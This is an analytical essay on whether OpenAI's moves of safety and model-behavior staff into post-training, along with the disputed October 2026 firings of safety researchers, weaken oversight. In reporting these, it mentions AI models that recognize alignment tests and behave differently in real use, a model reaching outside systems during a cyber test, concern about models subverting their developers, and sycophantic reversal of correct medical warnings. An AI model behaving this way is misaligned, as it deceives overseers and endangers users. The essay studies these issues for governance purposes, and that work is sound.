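OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives an idea of what such a role could involve. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it is still working towards full safety cases. Whoever writes such a document needs to know what the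 training data and rewards contain during the run, which would be hard for a team that sees only finished models.

Chen had a mandate to integrate teams well before he used integration as an argument about safety. Altman announced Chen's promotion on OpenAI's site in March 2025, writing that Chen would push the frontier "in capability and safety" and tightly integrate research with product development. The benefit Altman named for integration was that research would turn into popular products faster.

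### One fault under both arrangements

Suppose a model correctly warns a user not to combine two medicines, but apologizes and withdraws the warning when the user replies, "I don't think that's right." To fix this, staff follow much the same steps as for the bad-plan rule, this time with example conversations in which the model politely stands by its answer. Suppose also that the first attempt goes too far, so the model won't change its answer even when the user is right, and staff need a second round.

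A team outside post-training can write the test and check the result, but it has to ask other people to do the steps in between, which a team inside can do itself. The figures below are invented and only illustrate where the time might go.

| Step | Days, team outside post-training | Days, team inside post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault and write a test | 3 | 3 |
| Find a training engineer to take it on | 6 | 0 |
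| Write examples and adjust the grader | 5 | 3 |
| Run a small trial | 2 | 2 |
| Check the result and report back | 3 | 1 |
| Second round, after the model turns stubborn | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 13 |

Either team's fix has to wait for the next big training run, which has a cutoff date for new data. Say the next cutoff is 20 days away, later ones follow every 42 days, and training and testing take 10 days after each cutoff. The inside team makes the first cutoff, so users get its fix on day 30. The outside team misses it by six days and has to wait until day 62, so users get its fix on day 72. The outside team's work took only 13 days longer, but its fix reaches users six weeks later.

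Some of that is bad luck, since a cutoff 30 days away would have suited both teams. Averaged over all possible cutoff dates, the outside team's fix arrives 13 days later than the inside team's, however often the company trains. But the pace of training does affect how many models go out with a fault that staff already know about. The chance that a cutoff falls between the two teams' finishing dates is

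chance = extra days of work ÷ days between cutoffs

With a new run every 26 weeks, this is 13 ÷ 182, or about 7 percent. With a new run every six weeks, it is 13 ÷ 42, or about 31 percent. A slow handover that hardly mattered with releases half a year apart now lets nearly a third of known faults into an extra release. This supports Chen's point about shorter release cycles, if the handover really is slow.

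The zero-day wait in the table is the easiest figure to doubt. Yann Dubois said that perhaps only half of OpenAI's teams get their improvements into a given run, so a behavior team inside Post-Training probably has to wait too. If it waited the same six days as the outside team, the gap between the teams would shrink to seven days, and the chance of an extra faulty release would fall to about 17 percent. The company could also assign a training engineer to the outside team, which would remove most of its wait without changing anyone's manager.

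In 2026, OpenAI made a similar repair to a real model, which it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work on a task for long periods, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The repair took people who could write tests, change the training and build monitoring, which fits the case for putting them close together. But it began with a decision to pause access, which a team outside training can also call for.

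### Evidence that embedding works

The people who have argued in public for embedding safety staff are mostly the executives who did it, such as Chen and Sundar Pichai. Well-known safety researchers who have commented on OpenAI's organization, such as Jan Leike, mostly criticized it as they left. There also seems to be no public comparison of safety staff inside and outside training groups. OpenAI's experiment with small doses of "beneficial trait" data comes closest, because it shows that behavior data in the regular training mix can change a model broadly. It doesn't show whether the people who wrote the data had to belong to the training group.

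The closest evidence on the arrangement itself comes from a Norwegian financial company. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) follows a temporary team building an AI feature and the permanent product team that would later own it. The study draws on 18 interviews with 15 people, ten days of observation in each team's office and ten meetings. The data scientists began as internal consultants and later became full members of the temporary team. After that, the team depended less on outsiders and could do the work from beginning to end.

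This fits the worked example well, including the trouble that came next. The temporary team had to hand its feature to the permanent team, which worked elsewhere on a different schedule and had other priorities, so adoption depended on coordination between the two. But the separation had also helped the temporary team, because building the feature was exploratory work that ordinary delivery routines could not easily accommodate. If the same holds at AI developers, embedding may suit people who write graders better than people who do open-ended research on how AI affects society.

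The study can't show whether embedded staff make a product safer. The researchers looked at how people worked together and had no comparison group, and nobody expected the Norwegian data scientists to object to the product they were building.

A TNW article about OpenAI's Preparedness team makes a case for embedding risk staff. It argues that a central risk team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on," because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. It adds that many security organizations have moved their analysts next to the engineers and called it an improvement, though it names none. The argument is plausible, but the article also notes that embedding leaves no single team able to see the whole picture.

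### OpenAI's robotics team as a comparison

OpenAI merged its roboticists as well as its safety researchers into other parts of the company, so defenders of these moves can argue that a merger alone does not show that the company has downgraded safety.

OpenAI explained its robotics merger in more detail than most. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) broke the story in Fortune, and the company confirmed it. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, which must represent some of how the physical world works to produce realistic video. They then found they could apply general models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he would take the move as a signal that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem."

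Some outside evidence supports that judgment. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running on Astra succeeded at 74.8 percent of simulated object-handling tasks, compared with 51 percent for the best specialist robotics model in the ranking. Shi still sees a use for small specialist models, because large language models are slow and a robot that relies on one needs a constant connection to distant servers.

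OpenAI had already reorganized other specialist work. When it shut down the Sora app, it moved the Sora team into its world simulation research program, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The robotics team had grown out of the same program, so some staff may have gone through two mergers within a year. Other developers also mix specialists. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) describes leading AI developers putting researchers and engineers on the same teams throughout a project, with no handover of a finished model. But it covers research and engineering jobs, neither of which normally includes checking the other's work.

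The comparison shows that a merged team has not necessarily been downgraded, but OpenAI may still value the merged teams less than before, because companies also merge teams they want to spend less on. Shao notes that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs, with operating losses reported at $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. Dataconomy reported earlier in the year that the Sora and DALL-E teams had limited resources and that OpenAI had wound down several projects unrelated to language. On this evidence, OpenAI may have been cutting back everything outside its main models, including safety work.

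Outsiders can also judge robotics more easily than behavior work, since anyone can count how often a robot drops a cup. The merger followed a finding that the general model was good at the specialists' own task. Behavior staff are supposed to find fault with the general model, so its strength doesn't reduce the need for them. OpenAI can also reverse its decisions about robotics. It closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly for lack of robot data, and built a new one in 2024. If a company closed a safety team and rebuilt it four years later, it would have released many models without that team.

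### How training goals could change the team's work

The best argument against this view is that daily contact with training changes the behavior team as well as the model. Suppose the model that gave way to the user about the medicines is fixed, but people in trials rate the firmer version slightly lower because they don't like being told twice that they are wrong. An outside team would probably keep reporting the fault. Staff inside post-training share the group's targets, and their promotions depend on a manager who answers for those ratings, so they may settle for a weaker fix without anyone telling them to. Next time, they may look first for faults they can fix without lowering ratings.

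After a year of this, the team would have the same members and would still be writing data and graders, but it would be doing less safety work. The objection is therefore to the claim that the work stays the same, on which the whole view depends. Outsiders can't easily test that claim, because the job titles would be the same whether or not the work had changed.

In his memo, Chen treated the pace of training as a given that safety work has to adapt to. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, singled out his sentence about faster training as one that "deserves careful reading". In that sentence, Chen does not mention that training and releasing models more slowly would also ease the load on safety staff.

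David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards until he left, made a broader complaint about pace in The Atlantic. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thinks iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear, is no longer good enough for powerful systems. The worked example assumes that practice, since it measures only how soon a known fault gets fixed. Speed of repair may be a reasonable measure for flattery, although people in distress can come to harm while they wait. It is a poor measure for a model that can break into other companies' systems, because the first failure may do serious harm before anyone can fix the fault.

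Robinson also says, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, that models may recognize an alignment test, behave well to get a good score, and behave differently in real use. This could get worse if the same people write the training material and the tests, because the two are likely to resemble each other and the model may learn to pass the tests without learning the behavior they are meant to measure. The company can reduce this risk by having people outside the group write some of the tests and keep them secret, but that means keeping some safety staff outside the group.

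Defenders of integration answer that the merged organization still slows down when necessary. According to People Matters, OpenAI responded to Robinson's criticism by saying that it will stop training or delay a model if it needs to. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, a month after the safety teams began reporting to Glaese, while it strengthened its safeguards. This suggests that safety concerns can still affect training after the merger. It is weaker evidence about behavior work, because the pause came after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, and a gradual loss of interest in the problem of flattery would not cause similar alarm.

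OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data, unreleased models and OpenAI's researchers. One claim they will check is that training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers' intentions. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

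These assessors will get much of the access that Chen wants for safety staff without joining the organization they assess, so a company can give people that access without making them part of the organization. The assessors may notice if training goals begin to distort safety work on subversion. But none of Apollo's four claims concerns flattery, tone or how a model treats someone in distress, the work that OpenAI moved into Post Training in 2025.

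## The view that moved staff no longer count because they report to capability leaders

The Apollo assessors will work inside OpenAI but remain Apollo employees, so none of them should lose a promotion over a finding that annoys OpenAI's research managers. A behavior researcher in Post-Training lacks that protection. Her manager is a capability leader, whose own success depends mainly on how capable, popular or quickly released the models are. That manager can rank her projects, write her review and influence how much computing power her experiments get.

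Some critics conclude that a researcher who moves to a team under a capability leader should no longer count as safety staff, even if she does exactly the same work as before. They worry about what happens when she thinks a model isn't fit for release and her manager wants to release it. This concern applies even if she still cares about flattery by models.

### What an objection costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher comes across 100 possible faults in a year, and her confidence that each is serious is spread evenly from near zero to near certainty. She raises a fault only when she is sure enough to justify the trouble it will cause her. If her manager welcomes objections, she speaks up once she is 20 percent sure. If her manager has a launch date to meet and remembers false alarms at review time, she waits until she is 60 percent sure.

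| | Welcoming manager | Manager with a launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Faults she raises | 80 | 40 |
| Of those, real ones | 48 | 32 |
| Share of her objections that prove right | 60 percent | 80 percent |

The second manager never hears about 16 real faults that the first would have heard about. The researcher has not lied or changed her tasks. Because a larger share of her objections turn out to be right, an outsider who judged the team by the quality of its warnings would think it had improved.

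The example depends on capability leaders making it harder for staff to object. Many leaders probably welcome some objections, since a fault that embarrasses the company after release also hurts the product. The pressure not to object is likely to be strongest for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery.

### What former safety staff have said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, is the best-known person to have described this kind of pressure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders over its priorities, "until we reached a breaking point." Wccftech quotes him as writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. The Decoder concludes that OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise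 of computing power for the team.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI a month before Leike. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as people "sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. A headcount would record their departures without showing that they had stopped expecting anyone to listen.

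The newsletter aidatumpoint applies the argument to the July 2026 reorganization, which it says "places safety further from the decisions that govern the release cadence." But Mark Chen claimed that safety staff would have a more direct role in launch decisions. Both could be partly right, because a team can gain influence over how a model is trained while losing some say over when it ships.

Leike's experience fits this view less well than it first seems to. His team was separate from the product groups, and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist. It still struggled to get computing power, and Leike blamed the company's leadership as a whole. Neither he nor Kokotajlo proposed a way to count staff. Their accounts are good evidence that leaders' priorities can weaken a safety team, but they offer little evidence on whether moving a team makes this worse.

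### Five parts of independence

A team may have one kind of independence without the others. Outsiders could check each kind separately if companies released the right documents, but few of these documents are public.

| Part | What to ask | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion | Does the person who decides them also answer for release dates? | Review forms and bonus rules |
| Computing power | Can a training or product manager take it back in the middle of a project? | The allocation, with a log of changes |
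| Access to the board | Can staff reach directors without an executive's permission? | The rules of the board's safety committee |
| Freedom to publish | Who can block a paper, and on what grounds? | The publication policy and the number of papers blocked |
| Protection from dismissal | Must anyone outside the reporting line agree? | The dismissal policy |

The argument about pay and promotion is based more on incentives than on measurements. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) points out that the people who develop a model often also run the evaluations during its training. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, perhaps without realizing it. This seems very likely to happen sometimes, but he doesn't estimate how often.

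A separate reporting line would not necessarily give staff freedom to publish. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, he berated Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company, according to Fortune. Toner came under pressure even though, as a director, she had no manager at OpenAI deciding her pay. Freedom to publish matters most to policy researchers, because papers are much of what they produce.

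Access to the board matters because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett warns that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Mikita Balesni was one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. While he still worked there, he talked to a board member about a proposal on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, according to Hindustan Times. One conversation doesn't show that staff have a right to be heard, and OpenAI could have granted or refused such a right under any reporting line.

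### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company had been investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. In September its security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same time.

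In a 9 October note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of company policies on sensitive information went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in an open letter. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. The company has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said that using the messaging app Signal wasn't approved but was not the only reason for the firings.

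The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had named him to the team working with METR, and he says that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
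- Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, she says, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI says the access itself was not a problem, which leaves her case the hardest to understand.

The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI or the three researchers are right. OpenAI may have findings it will not release, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. If the researchers are right, safety staff at OpenAI can lose their jobs for doing their work. If OpenAI is right, the case shows only that safety staff must follow the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, and a rule protecting them from any dismissal would also protect someone who leaked.

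The dismissals may have affected other staff, whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organizations. Wang worries that employees will not tell auditors what is going on. Both are in dispute with the company, and an anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence.

A different reporting line probably would not have protected the three. OpenAI accused them of breaking rules on sensitive information, which a separate safety department would presumably have to follow too. In April 2024, a month before it dissolved Superalignment, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he also disputed the company's account. To protect staff in such cases, OpenAI would need someone outside management, perhaps a board committee, to review a dismissal before it takes effect.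 No public account of the October firings mentions such a review.

### Owning a risk and overseeing it

Banks and many other listed companies separate the people who run a risk from the people who check on them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts this arrangement to AI companies. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line helps the first with its expertise, but also monitors it and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management. It examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

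In the case of the model that withdrew its correct warning about two medicines, post-training staff, as the first line, would fix the fault. Second-line staff would set a limit on how often a model may withdraw a correct warning, and would object if the test for this seemed too easy. Internal auditors would check whether the second line had really questioned the test, and tell the directors if it had not.

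Under this scheme, behavior staff who write examples and graders inside Post-Training are risk owners. Schuett similarly places company lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for compliance, and in the second if they only advise and have no power to decide. But OpenAI's job advertisement for Post-Training asks the same staff to build both the training graders and the checks on whether a model is ready. Such staff are both owners and monitors, and they do their monitoring under a manager who wants the release.

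The EU makes a similar distinction in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The English text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, and divides responsibility for them into four parts:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
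- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development.
- **Assurance**, a check on whether the whole process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

Companies that sign the Code also commit to giving the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives and "sufficient independence" for those who assess risks, as well as protection from retaliation. But the wording on retaliation centers on people who give information to the authorities, so it might not have helped someone who talked to METR.

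The Code is voluntary. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after news of OpenAI's safety reorganization. Mia Glaese's title, VP of Research and Safety, combines two jobs that the Code's standard arrangement gives to different executives. OpenAI could still meet that standard by giving the monitoring role to another executive, but it is not clear from public reports who holds it.

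The distinction between owners and overseers makes the critics' case more reasonable but narrower. Moved staff are owners rather than overseers, and a company needs both. In Schuett's account, the first line has ultimate responsibility for managing risk, so it would be odd not to call its members safety staff. Critics could fairly count them separately and refuse to accept them as a substitute for people who can challenge a release from outside.

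Under this distinction, the 2025 merger may also have changed less than critics think. Schuett advises companies to avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. OpenAI's Model Behavior team already wrote rules and helped train models before the merger, so it may have been a risk owner all along. To show otherwise, critics would need evidence that the team had some power to challenge releases before August 2025, and no such evidence is public.

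The evidence that the three lines work is also thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full scheme reduces risk, and he notes that it did not prevent past scandals, though poor implementation could explain that. The studies he found concern internal audit. In one, a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without audits. The survey measured only perceptions and did not cover safety researchers. Still, critics of the scheme have identified a weakness similar to the complaint about moved staff. Second-line teams are often too close to the people making the profits and adopt their appetite for risk.

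### How far up the line to look

Every ordinary reporting line in a company ends with the chief executive, who is responsible for its products and revenue. A rule that excludes anyone who reports to a capability leader at any level therefore excludes the entire safety staff of nearly every AI developer. A useful rule has to specify how far up the reporting line it applies.

Whether OpenAI's safety systems staff count depends on which manager the rule uses to classify them. They work under Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese reports to Chen, who is under Altman. The staff all count if the rule stops at Jain, and none of them do if it stops at Chen. If it stops at Glaese, the answer depends on whether one looks at her new title or at her background in alignment. A rule that stops at the first manager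 is also easy to satisfy, because a company can give any team a head with "safety" in the job title.

One reply is to borrow the Code's rule and look only at the executives who run the company. Staff would count as independent if the executive above them did not also run research or product. This rule is clear, and a company could not satisfy it by renaming a middle manager. But it was written to decide who should monitor risk, not to classify every researcher below the executives.

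Another reply is that some reporting lines bypass the chief executive. Internal auditors report to the board, so they would pass even a strict rule. But using data up to 2024, Schuett found no public sign that leading AI developers had an internal audit team or a chief risk officer, so a strict rule would count almost nobody. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves open who should do the audits, because developers want to protect their secrets but the work requires independence. Reporting to the board also has limits, because senior management can win auditors over, and the directors who fired Altman in 2023 soon had to resign while he returned.

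A better stopping point may be the lowest manager whom both sides of a dispute share. A separate reporting line is meant to bring disagreements to someone who has to listen to both sides, even if that person is under commercial pressure. Suppose behavior staff want a firm warning about the medicines and the training staff want higher user ratings. If both groups work under the head of Post-Training, he can settle the matter without anyone above him hearing of it. If the behavior team sits elsewhere, the dispute has to go higher, to an executive who may also be thinking about lawsuits and regulators.

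This test lets observers compare a team before and after a move, even though the same chief executive is at the top both times. It requires the old organization chart, and it doesn't show whether the shared manager is fair. For the Model Behavior team, the missing fact is whom Joanne Jang reported to before August 2025. If she reported to Chen, the merger let Max Schwarzer settle disputes that would previously have reached the chief research officer. If she already reported to someone in Post Training, the merger changed very little by this test.

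## The view that personality and refusal tuning was mostly product work, and what the staff do after a move

If Joanne Jang's team wasn't mainly doing safety work, it matters much less whom she reported to before August 2025. On this view, people who adjust a chatbot's warmth, the length of its answers and its readiness to refuse are making a product that customers enjoy and come back to, so moving them into the group that prepares the product only corrects how they were classified. The view also implies that OpenAI lost no safety staff in the merger, because the 14 researchers were never safety staff.

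Mark Chen gave a different reason for the merger, so the case for this view depends on what the work involved. Some of the work fits the view well. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after users found it cold, though its curt replies had put hardly anyone in danger. Reducing over-refusal, a model's habit of declining harmless requests, is also largely product work. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill" protects nobody and drives customers away.

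This view applies only to the staff who worked on model behavior and refusals. The policy researchers in AGI Readiness did not work on making ChatGPT more pleasant, so their work can't be classed as product work on these grounds.

### When a pleasant answer does harm

Problems arise when the answer a user would enjoy most is bad for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. A reply meant only to please would just accept the compliment. OpenAI instead trained the model to thank the user, explain that it is there to add to what other people give, not to replace them, and ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

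Product goals may have helped create this problem, because warmth attracts users and some of them may become attached to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the new training as a shift from OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

Staff also use the same methods for both kinds of work. For crisis conversations, OpenAI mapped and measured the possible harms, checked its definitions with outside experts, post-trained the model, changed the product around it, and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. Apart from the clinicians' involvement, these are the steps of the bad-plan rule. It is less clear whether the same people at OpenAI did both kinds of work, because the company published the post under its own name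 without naming the teams involved.

### Sorting the tasks

A workable way to sort the tasks is by the consequences of mistakes. A task is product work if mistakes would only make the product worse, and safety work if they could hurt someone, including a user who liked the answer. Many tasks are both, because a single change to the model affects how useful it is and how much harm it can do.

| Task | Sort | Reason |
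|---|---|---|
| Setting the default warmth, humor and length of answers | Product | A wrong setting irritates people, who can usually change it |
| Matching tone to each user | Product | True as long as only the tone changes; a model that also adapts its facts is flattering the user |
| Cutting needless refusals | Both | Users get more help, but the same change can let a dangerous request through |
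| Reducing flattery | Both, mainly safety | Honest advice makes a better product, but users often reward flattery |
| Getting facts right and admitting doubt | Both | Accuracy sells, and a wrong answer about medicine can injure someone |
| Reducing political slant | Both | Slanted answers put off customers and could also sway a lot of voters |
| Deciding when an agent acts without asking | Both | It saves the user time, but an unwanted action can do lasting damage |
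| Replying to someone with suicidal thoughts or delusions | Safety | A bad reply can cost a life |
| Discouraging unhealthy attachment to the model | Safety | Success may mean that some people use the product less |
| Refusing help with weapons or attacks | Safety | The people at risk are usually not the user, so user ratings miss the harm |

The product view is right about the first two rows but wrong about the last three, where a company that cared only about keeping users happy would have little reason to do the work, or none until it was sued. The known duties of the Model Behavior team, mainly shaping the models' personality and reducing sycophancy, fall mostly between these two groups. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the 14 researchers divided their time between those duties, and a team that worked almost entirely on tone would be very different from one that worked almost entirely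 on reducing flattery.

Cutting refusals is the hardest change to classify, because it can please users while also removing protection. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text than its predecessor in internal testing, and that OpenAI added further safeguards for adults and minors. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported another drop. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.857 to 0.806 on requests for sexual content and from 0.867 to 0.703 on requests for gore. OpenAI relied partly on a filter outside the model to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users. It did not say whether it had loosened the model on purpose. If it had, the staff who did so were improving the product, and other staff then had to limit the effects.

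### Safety tests that mostly track general capability

A harsher version of the product view is that developers present ordinary improvements as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They took 26 chat models and scored each on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined the results into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched:

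correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank fourth, fifth, third, second and first at resisting flattery. The differences between their two ranks are 3, 3, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these add up to 38. The correlation is 1 − 228 ÷ 120, or −0.9, so the more capable models in this invented group tend to flatter users more.

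In the real data, the 12 capability tests matched one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Results for tests close to behavior work varied widely.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer, as graded by a model | 78.7 percent |
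| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two unnamed models | 62.1 percent |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8 percent |

This supports the product view for two tasks, making a model that people prefer and reducing common errors. Both look much like making a more capable model, so a developer could report progress on them by training a bigger one. But the result for sycophancy counts against the view. In these models sycophancy got worse as capability rose, so a company that only improved its models in the usual way would have ended up with more of it. Someone has to work on sycophancy separately, which is the best reason in the data to count that work as safety.

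These correlations describe tests, though, and are a poor way to classify staff. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models. They accept that it may still be a good way to compare training methods on a single model. A researcher who makes one model more honest without making it more capable may therefore be doing real safety work, even if scores on her test track capability across 26 models.

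Later research has made the labels on safety tests look even less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that rankings on safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. Two tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than two tests of the same subject. Rankings on BBQ accuracy, a measure of bias, followed reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model, so a team that improves this score may have improved the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

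Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, has a model read records of what an agent did and label each record safe or unsafe. Its main score rewards catching unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones. A model that labels everything unsafe scores

2 × p ÷ (1 + p)

where p is the share of records that really are unsafe. With p at 0.527, the score is 0.690, which beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

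Tests of refusals can have the same weakness. If a test contains only dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, and removing needless refusals seems to make the model less safe or no better. Including harmless requests as well solves this, so staff who work on over-refusal are also doing part of what a safety test needs. On this point, the product view separates product work from safety work too sharply.

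Wang and colleagues also found that one R-Judge measure's correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.85 on their first nine models to 0.16 on 20 models. This is a reason to treat exact correlations with caution. *Safetywashing* covers only slightly more models (26), all from 2024 or earlier, and today's models might rank differently.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that safety tests are about what a model could do to people rather than how well it performs. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but someone could reasonably judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon. If that is right, a safety score's correlation with capability can show that the score is misleading, but not that the people trying to prevent the harm were doing product work.

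### What OpenAI now advertises for

OpenAI's job advertisements are the closest thing to a public description of behavior staff's duties since the merger. *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, from June 2026, and *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, from September, list the same duties, but the salary range rose from $295,000–$445,000 to $380,000–$500,000. Companies don't usually raise pay like that for work they consider minor.

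Much of the text reads like a description of product work. OpenAI wants people who are excited by "ambiguous capability problems", where the evidence is noisy and the failures are hard to count. They will work with the ChatGPT and Codex teams to turn "consumer insight" into model improvements, and study which behaviors lead to trust, satisfaction, "continued use" and successful results. Apart from the standard company statement at the end, OpenAI mentions safety once, in a list of groups the new employee should be able to work with. The list includes "safety boundaries", which is probably a slip for safety teams. Either way, it suggests OpenAI expects other people to do the safety work.

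Some of the duties still fall on the safety side of the table. OpenAI says personality covers much more than writing style, including whether an agent "handles disagreement honestly" and takes initiative at the right moments. The model in the medicines example did not disagree honestly, and an agent that takes initiative at the wrong moment could delete someone's files.

The advertisement's mention of "continued use" should worry people who care about flattery, because a person may use ChatGPT heavily either because it is good at her job or because she has stopped calling her friends. Unless staff separate the two kinds of use, a grader built on that signal would reward the attachment that OpenAI's crisis training tries to discourage. The advertisement also lists trust and successful outcomes, so staff may well separate them, but OpenAI doesn't describe how.

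The Personality and Model Behavior team, which has kept the old team's name, is part of a group called Personal AGI. In its advertisement for the team, OpenAI asks for someone "passionate about product-driven research" to work on models that "feel uniquely tailored to each user". The duties are research on personalization and behavior, tests, training pipelines and new post-training methods, and don't include safety. The team's subjects include emotional intelligence and how models "interact thoughtfully with users", which could cover people in distress.

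These advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI now presents personality work as product and capability research. Without an advertisement for the same team from before August 2025, we can't tell whether the merger caused this. Recruiters also choose words that attract applicants, so the advertisements may not match the work. A researcher who joins to study taste may spend most of her first year working on the model's tendency to flatter users.

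### Rules and careers after the merger

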